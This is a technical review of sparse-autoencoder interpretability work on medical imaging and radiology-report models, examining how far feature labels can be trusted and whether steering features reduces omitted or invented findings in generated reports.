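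This kind of search can show whether MAIRA-2 has features for pneumothorax, at a tiny fraction of the cost of 3.3 million calls. It can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for, such as the one that responded to an image's position in the prompt. It also depends on the list of findings, and a search based on CheXpert's broad classes couldn't distinguish a breathing tube from a catheter.

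## How far can the labels be trusted?

A label can score well and still be a poor guide to when its feature is active. Detection scoring uses a small, artificial set of examples, and in several studies the same language model writes and grades the labels.

### What the detection score misses

Bouzid and colleagues treat an F1 of 0.5 as random performance, but a judge who always answers "active" gets 0.67. A strict judge who marks 30 of 100 active examples as active, and no inactive ones, gets only 0.46. Subtracting the false-positive rate (the share of inactive examples marked as active) from recall is fairer. The strict judge then gets 0.3, and a judge who ignores the examples gets 0 on average.

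A balanced test also hides how rare most features are. If a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and the label has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then its precision on ordinary text is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%, the balanced F1 is 0.97. MAIRA-2's feature for a raised hemidiaphragm has that score, although Bouzid and colleagues don't publish its recall or false-positive rate. The same label does much worse as the feature gets rarer:

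| Share of tokens on which the feature is active | Precision of the label |
|---|---|
| 50% (the balanced test) | 97% |
| 1.6% (average MAIRA-2 feature) | 34% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.03% (raised hemidiaphragm) | 1% |

In the team's sample of 500,000 tokens, such a label would correctly pick out about 154 tokens and wrongly pick out about 15,000.

A recall of 97% means that the label nearly always fits when the feature is active, but the low precision means that the feature is often inactive even where the label fits. The label is therefore more reliable for interpreting an active feature than for using the feature to find every case of a raised hemidiaphragm.

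Some false positives are almost unavoidable, because the label describes a report while the feature is active only on particular tokens. Suppose one report in 50 mentions a raised hemidiaphragm, and the judge marks every token after the mention as active. If the mention comes halfway through on average, the judge is wrong on about 1% of inactive tokens. Those errors alone would limit precision to about 3%.

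A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure false-positive rates this low. Even a judge that makes no mistakes on them could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% would take roughly 10,000 inactive examples without an error. Searching the reports for "hemidiaphragm" and recording where the feature is active would take less computation, because it requires no language model.

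The active examples come only from each feature's strongest activations, so the score also doesn't cover weaker activations, where the feature may respond to something else.

### What the labeller can see

GPT-4o labelled MAIRA-2's features from text alone, because two papers from 2024 had questioned whether GPT-4 models could interpret X-rays reliably. Adding the findings section didn't help, but images still might, since radiologists don't write down everything in an image. For example, a feature could respond to a strip of black padding, which a radiologist wouldn't report.

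In 2024 Abdulaal and colleagues had the same problem with SAE-Rad, which uses written reports to label features of RAD-DINO, the image encoder that MAIRA-2 also uses. The autoencoder has 49,152 features. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the reports on the ten images that activated the feature most and looked for what they had in common. It received no reports on images that left the feature inactive, so it had little basis for telling a distinctive finding from one common in all chest X-rays. In a printed example, Claude found an enlarged heart in most of the first seven reports, but one of the seven mentioned no abnormality of the heart or aorta.

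The evidence for SAE-Rad's labels is indirect because it comes from finished reports, which can be fairly accurate even if many individual labels are wrong. Claude combined the labels of each image's active features into a report, and Abdulaal and colleagues compared the results with radiologists' reports using RadFact, which checks the facts sentence by sentence. SAE-Rad scored 37.2, compared with 50.4 for MAIRA-2 and 30.0 for copying the report of the most similar training image. Since SAE-Rad did better than copying, its labels must contain real information. A specialist radiologist also reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports, and SAE-Rad's needed 7% fewer edits than those of the other systems.

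Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma as the labeller and gave it the X-rays. They instructed it to be "precise and creative" and allowed labels that didn't fit every image. These instructions may explain labels that combine several findings, such as "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema".

A newer general-purpose model has since labelled X-ray features from images. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO to find shortcuts that a classifier might use to detect a pneumothorax. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. The team kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without a pneumothorax, and Claude Opus 5.5 described what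 each one highlighted.

Claude also scored each feature from 0 to 10. When the prompt was about tubes, drains and lines, 24 features scored at least 8. When it covered any cue that isn't evidence of pneumothorax, 38 did, including features for ECG leads, printed text and image borders. A labeller that uses only reports would probably miss most of those.

Fel and colleagues then tested the selected features as a group. They used the features' activations to rank 600 X-rays and computed an eight-dimensional subspace from the differences between high-ranking and low-ranking images. Separately, they computed a direction for "drain" from existing annotations. The subspace contained about 98% of that direction's length, whereas a random subspace of the same size would contain about 10%. The subspace wasn't fully independent of the annotations, because the team had used them to make sure that half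 of the 600 images showed a drain. The test also doesn't show whether each label is right.

The 2024 objection to image-based labelling therefore seems outdated for objects with a distinctive shape, such as drains and leads. Fel and colleagues' test doesn't show whether Claude can distinguish between kinds of haziness in the lungs, as many of MedCLIP's labels require. For MAIRA-2, the labeller would need the text as well as the images, since a feature in the language model can depend on either.

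Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey of 138 autoencoder studies appeared in October 2026, grade the evidence for a label. It is weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature, and moderate if the label predicts activation on new examples, both active and inactive. Stronger evidence requires difficult inactive examples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. These criteria give the following grades:

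| Study | What the labeller saw | Test of the labels | Evidence for single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | reports on ten images | quality of the finished reports | weak |
| Bouzid and colleagues | text around each token | GPT-4o on new texts | moderate |
| Renzulli and colleagues | X-rays | MedGemma on 60 X-rays | moderate at best |
| Fel and colleagues | X-rays with highlighted regions | comparison of the whole group with drain annotations | weak |

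The grade for Renzulli and colleagues is qualified with "at best" because they don't say whether they kept the X-rays used for naming features out of the test. If a feature is active on only a few dozen images, the naming and test sets could overlap considerably.

### MedCLIP's features against its raw units

Renzulli and colleagues made the most direct medical comparison between an autoencoder's features and the units of the original embedding. Their test with pasted images supports using a linear method on MedCLIP, but it doesn't show whether any particular label is accurate. They then measured how specific the features are to clinical classes, and how well MedGemma's labels for the features predict which images activate them.

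To measure specificity, they computed the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between feature $i$ and each of 14 classes on 2,800 X-rays, 200 per class. They converted the correlations into shares and took the entropy:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{|\rho_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{i,k}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{i,j}\log_2 p_{i,j}$$

The entropy is 0 if a feature correlates with only one class, and 3.81 if it correlates equally with all 14.

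The autoencoder's average entropy is slightly lower than that of the raw units, 2.25 against 2.38, but the difference probably overstates its advantage. The team tried several settings and selected the one with the best entropy on the same 2,800 images, whereas the raw embedding had no settings to tune. The measure also ignores how strong the correlations are. A feature that correlates only with effusion gets a perfect 0 whether the correlation is 0.02 or 0.9.

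The autoencoder produced 21 distinct labels that reached about 70% accuracy, against two for the raw units, but it had many more chances, with about 5,700 active features against 512 raw units. If the team tested all of them, the success rates are nearly identical, at 0.37% for the autoencoder and 0.39% for the raw units. The autoencoder's true rate could be higher, because the team removed repeated labels from the list. Their plot of accuracy, which doesn't depend on the number of units, also shows a larger share of autoencoder features with high accuracy, though they describe the overall shapes of the distributions as similar.

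Some of the 21 labels may be on the list by chance. Each test had 60 images, and a judge who guesses gets at least 42 right (70%) about 0.13% of the time. Across 5,700 features, guessing would produce seven or eight scores that high. Seventeen of the labels scored 0.72 or more, while guessing would produce about three such scores. The other four scored 0.70, and guessing would produce about that many. The best label scored 0.82, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

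As a control, the team also shuffled the labels among the autoencoder's features. Accuracy fell, so the labels carry information about their features, but the control doesn't show how specific the labels are. Nine of the 21 labels mention edema (fluid in the lung tissue), and a label for one of those features might also fit several others. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test for this, called descriptive collision, which checks whether an explanation also fits unrelated features.

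Shuffling also cannot reveal a consistent mistake by MedGemma, because the same model was used both to label the features and to test those labels. If MedGemma classified every hazy lung as edema, it would repeat the mistake in the test, and the label would score well.

### Checks against lesions, cells and altered images

Researchers can test features without a language model by comparing them with medical experts' annotations. Nakka kept the top 5% of positions in each Mammo-CLIP feature's heat map and drew boxes around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with an annotated box around a mass or suspicious calcification was at least 25% of the area the two boxes covered together.

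This method may explain why the top mass features scored slightly higher than the calcification features, even though the mass features appeared to fit their regions less well. The 5% cutoff selects the same area whatever the size of the lesion, so a feature centred on a tiny calcification can produce a box that is far too large. Checking only whether the feature's strongest activation falls inside the marked region would be fairer to small lesions.

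The scores did differ between two versions of the model. After fine-tuning on the task, the best calcification feature scored 0.28 and the best mass feature 0.32. Without fine-tuning, no feature scored above 0.09. The autoencoder and scoring method were the same, so the difference must come from the model, although Nakka trained the autoencoder on the fine-tuned version, which gives that version an advantage.

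Comparing heat maps with marked lesions also revealed features that have nothing to do with the disease. Feature 15699 is active on the image background, yet it is among the ten features most associated with calcifications. Nakka ranked features by their average activation on images with the finding, so a feature that is strongly active on every image ranks high. Subtracting its average activation on images without the finding would lower its rank.

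Nakka takes this feature as evidence that the model partly relies on confounders. Its activity alone is weak evidence, because a feature that is equally active with and without calcifications can't help a classifier tell them apart. He also switched off the top features and found that accuracy fell sharply once more than ten were off. But he switched them off in groups, so the effect of feature 15699 alone is unknown.

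Researchers can check labels more precisely in pathology because they can count cells. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports features whose activations correlate strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in an image. Researchers can use these counts to test how strongly a feature responds, which detection scoring does not measure.

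Abdulaal and colleagues also checked the labels by raising or lowering a feature and looking at the resulting image. To do this, they trained an image generator to reconstruct X-rays from RAD-DINO's summary vectors. Changing the pacemaker feature added or removed a pacemaker, and changing the enlarged-heart feature altered the heart. These examples are convincing, but the team shows only two of the 49,152 features, and both concern large, obvious structures. The generator could also add details that usually accompany a finding in its training data.

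### What clinicians found

Clinicians can judge features that have no matching annotations. In *Histoscope* (2026), Hossain, Bell and colleagues asked two pathologists to review image panels for features of UNI, a model that encodes microscope images. Working blind, the pathologists judged that 82% of the panels showed a single concept. The autoencoder was trained on images of colorectal tissue and is large, with 49,152 features and 250 active per image patch, according to the model card, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

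The pathologists agreed with the software on all 50 panels it had classified as showing one concept. If the software's classification were uninformative and each agreement had an 82% chance, the probability of 50 agreements in a row would be about one in 20,000. The software ranks features by how selective they are for diagnostic classes, so this result supports using selectivity to find coherent features. However, the pathologists judged whether the images belonged together, which is easier than deciding whether a written label describes them correctly.

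In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained autoencoders on text embeddings used to search medical literature and had MedGemma label the features. To test the labels, they gave five clinicians a label and a passage and asked them to rate, on a four-point scale, whether the feature would be active. The averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations.

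The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical label. Finding no false positives in only 15 inactive passages is also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 18%, which would be far too high for a rare feature.

Across a broader set of features, MedGemma's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the actual activations. On five other collections of medical text, the average fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. Bouchacourt and Brison separated the test passages from the labeling data more carefully than most researchers do, excluding every passage from an article that had contributed to a label.

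Simple lists of distinctive words from the texts that activated each feature predicted activation as well as MedGemma's labels did on the original collection, with a correlation of 0.44. A written label can therefore sound more informative than a word list without predicting activation any better. Running the same comparison on MAIRA-2 would show whether GPT-4o's labels capture more than the vocabulary of the reports.

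### Would an untrained network score as well?

None of the checks so far shows whether the features reflect anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues raised this problem for language models in 2025. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got overall interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on networks with learned weights in several of the settings tested.

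A network with random weights still turns different inputs into different activations, and it often turns similar inputs into similar activations. The word "clips" would enter a randomised copy of MAIRA-2's language model as a particular vector, and the residual stream would carry that vector forward. An autoencoder could learn a feature for it. GPT-4o could then correctly label the feature "surgical clips", and the label would score well even though the network had learned nothing about surgery.

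MAIRA-2's features for particular words, such as "however", are probably the most likely to appear in a network with random weights too. Features that depend on a comparison between two X-rays should be harder to obtain from random weights, because the network has to combine information from different places. Bouzid and colleagues don't report a random-network control, so it's unclear how many of the 288 well-labelled features depend on training.

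When a random network also scores well, a high score isn't evidence that the trained model learned the concept, though the labels may still be correct. Shuffling the labels, as the MedCLIP study did, doesn't resolve this, because correct labels for an untrained network would also score worse when shuffled.

Testing what the features are useful for can distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the CT and MRI study by Wesp and colleagues, the random control had a high variance explained but was poor at recognising anatomy. The pathology study compared its model with one trained on natural images, in which the features that track cell counts didn't appear. This is a stricter control than random weights, because a model trained on natural images has already learned to recognise shapes and textures. Both results suggest that medical training adds something the features can reveal, though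 they concern image encoders and not models that write reports.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026), an assessment of image models, gives a further reason not to rely on a single score. The team trained autoencoders in 27 configurations on photographs of birds, objects and animals. A vision-language model described each of 16 pieces of every image. A language model used those descriptions to label a feature and to predict how strongly each piece of a new image would activate it. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths.

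This score had no strong correlation with reconstruction quality, sparsity or a separate measure of whether a feature responds to similar images. For one image encoder and dataset, the three autoencoder types compared as follows:

| Type | Variance explained | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| TopK | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The type of autoencoder with the worst reconstruction had the best labels. A medical team that chooses an autoencoder by reconstruction or entropy therefore can't assume that its features will be the most understandable.

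Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in two ways. When they shuffled the descriptions, the average score dropped from 0.35 to about zero. They also had people do the same task for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model was more accurate than the average participant on both features.

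The team also points out that describing images in words loses visual detail, and that many of the resulting labels were generic. A low score may therefore be due to a poor description rather than a poor feature.

Running the random-network control on MAIRA-2 would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomise the weights of its language model, train an autoencoder on the same studies and label a random sample of features from each version. With 500 features per version, they would expect only about nine of the real model's labels to score above 0.75, too few to compare the versions reliably on that measure. Comparing the full distributions of scores would use all 1,000 features. Scoring word features separately from those that require the image would also help, because random weights are most likely to reproduce the word features.

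## Do the features control what the model writes?

A label can predict when a feature is active even if the model doesn't use that feature. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the feature and checking whether the report changes to match.

A failed test doesn't prove the label wrong. The edit may have been too weak or too strong, or later layers may not use what the feature represents.

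### Adding a direction or adding a difference

Bouzid and colleagues add the same multiple of a feature's direction at every token of the prompt and the report, whether or not the feature was active there. The edit can therefore introduce a concept that the model had not represented.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues change some of the feature strengths $z$ to get $z'$, and add only the difference this makes, with $d_j$ as the direction of feature $j$:

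$$\delta = \mathrm{decode}(z') - \mathrm{decode}(z) = \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\delta$$

Blending the edited reconstruction into the stream would also bring in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the last term here:

$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{decode}(z') = h + \alpha\,\delta + \alpha\,(\mathrm{decode}(z) - h)$$

The cosine similarities of 0.969 to 0.985 at RadVLM's edited layers still leave an error at least 17% to 25% as long as the activation itself. In the team's trials, blending damaged the reports sharply once $\alpha$ reached 0.25.

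The method zeroes harmful features and doubles helpful ones, then scales the change by $\alpha$, which is 0.2 for RadVLM. A harmful feature with a strength of 5 therefore acts like one of 4, and a helpful feature of the same strength acts like one of 6. Both edits leave an inactive feature at zero, so the method can't add a concept that the model hasn't represented at that token.

### Steering MAIRA-2

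Bouzid and colleagues tried eight strengths between 1 and 100. They chose 10 and −10, which produced noticeable changes without moving the model too far from its normal behaviour. The average activation at layer 15 has a length of 22.34, so if the feature's direction has length 1, as is usual, either strength shifts the activation by about 45% of that length.

The researchers steered 67 of the original 74 features, leaving out those that describe only the input or concern low lung volumes. They were looking for the best case, so they included features that are often active, which had worked better in early trials. A typical MAIRA-2 feature would probably respond less well to steering.

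MAIRA-2 wrote reports for 7,906 validation studies with and without each edit, producing about 530,000 steered reports at the positive strength alone. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and gave an on-target score for changes to the intended concept and an off-target score for changes to anything else, both from 0 to 1. The team counted any score above 0.1 as a change.

Unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely as intended. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. For three features, including those for rib fractures and scoliosis, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways while the intended concept hardly changed.

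The feature with the 11.3% stands for clear lungs. In one example, the original report described a new opacity "concerning for pneumonia", and the steered report described the lungs as clear. GPT-4o gave this edit the best possible scores, 1.0 on target and 0.0 off target. The edit matched the feature's label, but the same change to a patient's report could be dangerous, so a high steering score shouldn't count as evidence that an edit is safe.

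Steering a feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added a small pneumothorax, a second pleural effusion and "tips in the esophagus" to the report, but no mention of a telephone call, even though the label has a detection score of 0.86. The feature may represent an urgent finding, such as a pneumothorax, that radiologists would report by phone, while the label describes the note they write afterwards. If so, the steering result is better evidence about the feature than its label is. Bouzid and colleagues had hoped that steering could stop models from inventing notes about such calls, but this example suggests that their labels may not be enough to find the right feature.

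Negative steering could fail to remove the intended finding in the same way. With the pacemaker feature at −10, the report still mentioned the pacemaker but no longer included a sentence about calcification of the aorta.

Features that activated more often tended to be easier to steer. Among 50 features with detection scores above 0.85, the rank correlation between activation frequency and on-target score was 0.40. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has learned frequent concepts better. With 50 features, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.6, so frequency is a weak guide to choosing features. On-target scores for positive and negative steering were strongly correlated, at 0.90 across all 67 features.

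### What counts as a successful edit?

The 35% of reports left unchanged include some that should not have changed. If a report already describes effusions on both sides, adding an effusion should not change it. The problem is worse for removal. If 5% of reports mention scoliosis, a perfect edit that removes scoliosis leaves 95% of reports unchanged but would score as a near-total failure. The fix would be to score additions only on reports without the concept and removals only on reports with it.

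Off-target scores can instead be too high. When the original report was vague (for example, "No significant interval change") and the steered one was detailed, GPT-4o counted the extra detail as off-target. The judge's instructions are also contradictory. They define the off-target score as how far the rest of the report "stayed unchanged", then add that 0 means no change. Ten worked examples probably made the intended meaning clear, but the team doesn't report checking the scores against a radiologist's.

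A more serious gap is the lack of a control that adds vectors in random directions. A vector almost half as long as the activation, added at every token, might disturb a report whatever its direction. Without that control, it isn't clear how many of the unintended changes come from the features and how many from the vector's length. Bouzid and colleagues suggest a method that would choose which tokens to edit and by how much.

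### Choosing features by their effect

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe their May 2026 study as, to their knowledge, the first to steer medical report generation with sparse autoencoders. They don't cite the MAIRA-2 test, which came ten months earlier. Unlike that test, their study aimed to produce better reports, so they chose features by how much each one affected errors and mostly set aside what the features meant.

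The team switches off each of the roughly 500 preselected features per layer, one at a time, and measures how often each type of error occurs. A feature becomes a candidate for suppression if switching it off reduces errors of some type, and a candidate for boosting if switching it off increases them. The team then edits the top candidates at four layers at once.

The whole procedure was repeated for two other chest X-ray models, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. The composite score in the table is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph (matching findings and the relations between them), 20% CheXbert (agreement on 14 diagnostic labels) and 10% BERTScore (similarity of wording).

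| Model | GREEN before and after | Composite before and after | Reported composite gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7, 28.8 | 31.5, 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5, 31.4 | 33.3, 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 22.3, 24.9 | 25.0, 29.2 | 17.0% |

The GREEN gains are statistically significant for all three models, but the 17.0% gain reported for CheXOne's composite score can't be right under the paper's own definition of the composite. CheXOne's four component scores rose by between 6.8% and 11.7%, and a weighted average can't rise by a larger percentage than its fastest-rising component. Recomputing the composite from the published components gives 26.6 before and 29.2 after, a gain of 9.7%. This is still the largest composite gain of the three models, and CheXOne had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

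### Fewer omissions, more false findings

The average score hides a trade. These are the clinically significant errors in RadVLM's 3,314 test reports:

| Error | Unedited | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
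| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

False findings rose by 21% and missing findings fell by 8%. RadVLM made more errors in total, yet its GREEN score went up.

GREEN uses a language model to compare a generated report with the radiologist's. With $M$ findings that match and $E$ significant errors, the score is

$$\mathrm{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M+E}$$

When a missing finding becomes a match, $M$ goes up by one and $E$ goes down by one, so the numerator grows and the denominator stays the same. A false finding only adds one to the denominator. A report with two matches and five errors scores 2/7, or 0.29. Recovering one missing finding raises the score to 3/7. If the model also invents three findings, the score is 3/10, or 0.30, slightly above the original score.

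One recovered finding offsets $1/\mathrm{GREEN}$ new errors. At RadVLM's average score of 0.277 that is 3.6 errors, considerably more than the paper's figure of about two. Steering added about 2.1 false, misplaced or misgraded findings for each omission it removed, so the score could still rise. A recovered finding offsets more errors in lower-scoring reports, with five at a score of 0.2 compared with 1.25 at 0.8.

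Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and defend it. They describe the result as more complete reporting with some repeated template phrases, and point out that missing a pneumothorax does more harm than mentioning a harmless variant. They also note that RadGraph, CheXbert and RadCliQ (a score fitted to radiologists' preferences) improved, and take this as confirmation that the gain isn't an artefact of GREEN. A hospital that needs fewer false findings could lower $\alpha$.

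The point about harm is fair, but the counts can't confirm or refute it because they don't distinguish findings the model recovered from findings it invented. The table excludes errors that GREEN classifies as clinically insignificant, so harmless variants shouldn't account for much of the increase. Repetition doesn't explain all of it either, since in one published example steering added a compressed vertebra that the radiologist's report doesn't mention.

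The agreement between metrics is weaker support than it looks, because they all favour recovered findings. The paper's appendix explains that RadGraph and RadCliQ do this in the same way as GREEN. CheXbert's F1 does too, since at a score of 47.7, one more recovered label raises the score even if it comes with up to three false ones.

On a second dataset, IU-Xray, steering with the same settings removed 850 omissions and added only 223 false findings, and total errors fell by 713. The team attributes the better balance to that dataset's shorter reports. However, the CheXbert score fell from 49.2 to 47.0.

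### A possible cause in the selection rule

Part of the rise in false findings may come from how the team combined its lists. A feature can be a candidate for suppression because of one error type and for boosting because of another. The team suppresses such features to minimise hallucinations.

Feature #30874 at layer 20 and feature #1925 at layer 16 are both on both lists. Switching off #30874 reduced omissions by 0.14 per report but added 0.33 false findings, the largest such increase at that layer. Switching off #1925 reduced wrong locations by 0.08 but added 0.37 omissions. Across all four error types, switching off #30874 added a net 0.31 errors per report, and switching off #1925 added 0.44. If the team applied its rule as written, the final edit weakens both features. Ranking features by their total effect would have put both on the boost list instead, and testing that version would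 need no new screening.

The paper interprets such opposing effects as a sign that hallucination has a separate structure for each error type. A simpler explanation for many of them could be that the features change how many findings the model mentions. A model that mentions fewer findings omits more, but it also invents fewer and has fewer chances to put one in the wrong place. At layer 16, switching off 80 of the 500 features reduced false findings and increased omissions, which is what would happen if those features made reports longer. Comparing report lengths would show how much of the pattern this explains.

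Choosing features by their effect also does little to test what they mean. Feature #1925 is active in all 9,951 validation studies, on about 17 tokens in each. The team suggests that it stands for incidental findings, because its three strongest examples mention old rib fractures and nerve stimulators. The feature clearly affects the reports, but three examples aren't enough to establish what it does in the others.

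### The cost of screening

Screening 500 features at four layers on 100 studies each takes

$$500 \times 4 \times 100 = 200{,}000$$

generated reports, plus the same number of GREEN evaluations. The team spent about 20 GPU-hours on this stage, or a third of a second per report. Screening every feature that ever activates at those layers, about 24,000 in all, would take 2.4 million reports and around 240 GPU-hours. That is about two thirds of what reinforcement learning cost for RadVLM.

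Even 200,000 reports leave only 100 per feature, which is few for effects this small. Suppose switching off a useless feature randomly adds or removes one omission in a fifth of reports. Its average effect over 100 reports then has a standard error of 0.045, and the best of 500 useless features would appear, by chance, to remove about 0.14 omissions per report. The best real candidate for reducing omissions at layer 16 removed 0.09. The largest harmful effects of switching features off, such as the 0.37 for #1925, are well beyond what chance would produce, so the boost lists are probably more reliable than the suppress lists.

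A second round that retested the best 50 features per layer on 1,000 new studies would take 200,000 reports, as many as the first round, and would cut the standard error to less than a third of its first-round value.

The preselection could also miss useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several steering methods and tasks on language models and found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores does not work best. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a classifier's direction for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding the fragments of a split concept to the list. MAIRA-2's two atelectasis features would be an easy pair to try together.

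### Which features transfer between models

The same feature number refers to unrelated features in different models, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared what the features do. For the top 100 features in each direction, they computed the share that mainly affects each of the four error types. To compare two models, they took the smaller and the larger of the two shares for each error type, then divided the sum of the smaller shares by the sum of the larger ones. Models with identical shares score 1.

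| Models compared | Boost features | Suppress features |
|---|---|---|
| RadVLM and LLaVA-Rad | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| RadVLM and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne | 0.75 | 0.41 |

They conclude that models share ways of writing good reports, such as working through the anatomy in order, but each hallucinates in its own ways. If so, a hospital would have to find new features to suppress for every model.

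The numbers support a weaker claim. Two unrelated sets of features can affect the same error types, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of the features are the same. False and missing findings make up 87% of RadVLM's errors of these four types, so most helpful features in any such model would probably affect one or the other. The lower scores for suppress features could also come from noise, because their measured effects are so small. On this measure, the confidence ranges for boost and suppress features overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne (0.56 to 0.94 and 0.45 to 0.71), although the paper states that they never do.

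No experiment moved an edit from one model to another. That would require matching the features' directions or training one dictionary on several models.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering the general language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting, the simplest method, worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either.

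In AxBench, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the target concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, as when an edit adds the concept but ruins the grammar.

Later work attributes much of the poor result to the choice of features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature's input and output roles using the words that its direction makes more likely in the output. The input score is high if the feature is active on those same words, and the output score is high if strengthening the feature actually brings them into the text. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores steered poorly even when they looked relevant to the concept.

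This could explain much of the MAIRA-2 result. Bouzid and colleagues chose features mainly by detection score, which measures when the input activates a feature. They removed a few obvious input features by hand but didn't measure output scores. Computing output scores for the 67 steered features would take little work and would show whether the failures occur mostly in features with low scores. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues cite this work as support for choosing features by measured effect.

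Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from autoencoders on AxBench's own test. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, discarded features with low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas Bouzid and colleagues used one strength for all. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the model. Prompting still did better, but Jørgensen and Hansen consider it a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions.

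Their edit sets a feature to a fixed strength, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error, which is equivalent to adding $\delta$ with $\alpha = 1$ in the difference method. Because the strength is fixed, the edit can switch on an inactive feature, unlike the doubling used for RadVLM. The approach could be tried on MAIRA-2 with radiologists' diagnostic labels in place of the tags.

Neither radiology study compares steering with prompting. MAIRA-2 expects a fixed prompt format, so extra instructions may not work well on it. RadVLM follows instructions, and asking it to mention every device and incidental finding might also reduce omissions, perhaps with the same rise in false findings. The medical evidence on this comparison so far comes from MedGemma, where rewriting questions into a fixed template achieved about two thirds of the benefit of switching off feature 3818.

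Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the gains from steering as moderate next to those from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and don't offer it as a replacement. Steering is attractive because it needs less compute, about 27 GPU-hours in total against 350. It also adds less than 5% to the time per report, and a hospital can switch it off.

### Editing the image side, or the training

Steering can also begin in the image encoder, before the language model starts writing. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, do this for general-purpose models, and choose the features anew for each image. They run the encoder on the image and on a noisy copy, and strengthen whatever the noise weakened:

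$$\tilde{z} = z(v) + \lambda\,\big(z(v) - z(v')\big)$$

Here $v$ is the clean image, $v'$ the noisy one and $\lambda$ the strength. The method needs no labels or screening, and it adds 14% to the running time. On questions about whether an object is in a picture, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.6% to 87.8%. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 55.1% to 51.2%.

Lyu and colleagues leave out ten features that are among the strongest on every image. Setting those to zero hardly changed accuracy, whereas setting each image's own strongest features to zero reduced it to 63.1%. They conclude that the image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. But the test shows only that the model needs these features to recognise objects, since any model would guess if most of what its encoder had detected were removed. One risk of using the method on X-rays is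 that noise could erase both a faint nodule and a speck of dust, and strengthening both would not help a radiologist.

Fel and colleagues use features while training a classifier instead of editing a finished model. Their training images for pneumothorax were a worst case, because every patient with the disease had a chest drain and no patient without it did. They added a penalty whenever the classifier's output depended on the directions associated with drains:

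$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\langle \nabla s(x), v\rangle\,\langle x, v\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

In this version of the penalty, $s$ is the classifier's score, $x$ is the activation and $v$ is a drain direction. The first factor is how strongly the score responds to $v$, and the second is how much of $v$ is present in the image's activation. The classifier can still represent the drain, as long as its score doesn't depend on the drain.

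Accuracy in the worst-performing of four groups (with and without the disease, with and without a drain) was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced figure using directions derived from the autoencoder's features, without drain labels to define them. Each group had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and 56% is barely better than chance.
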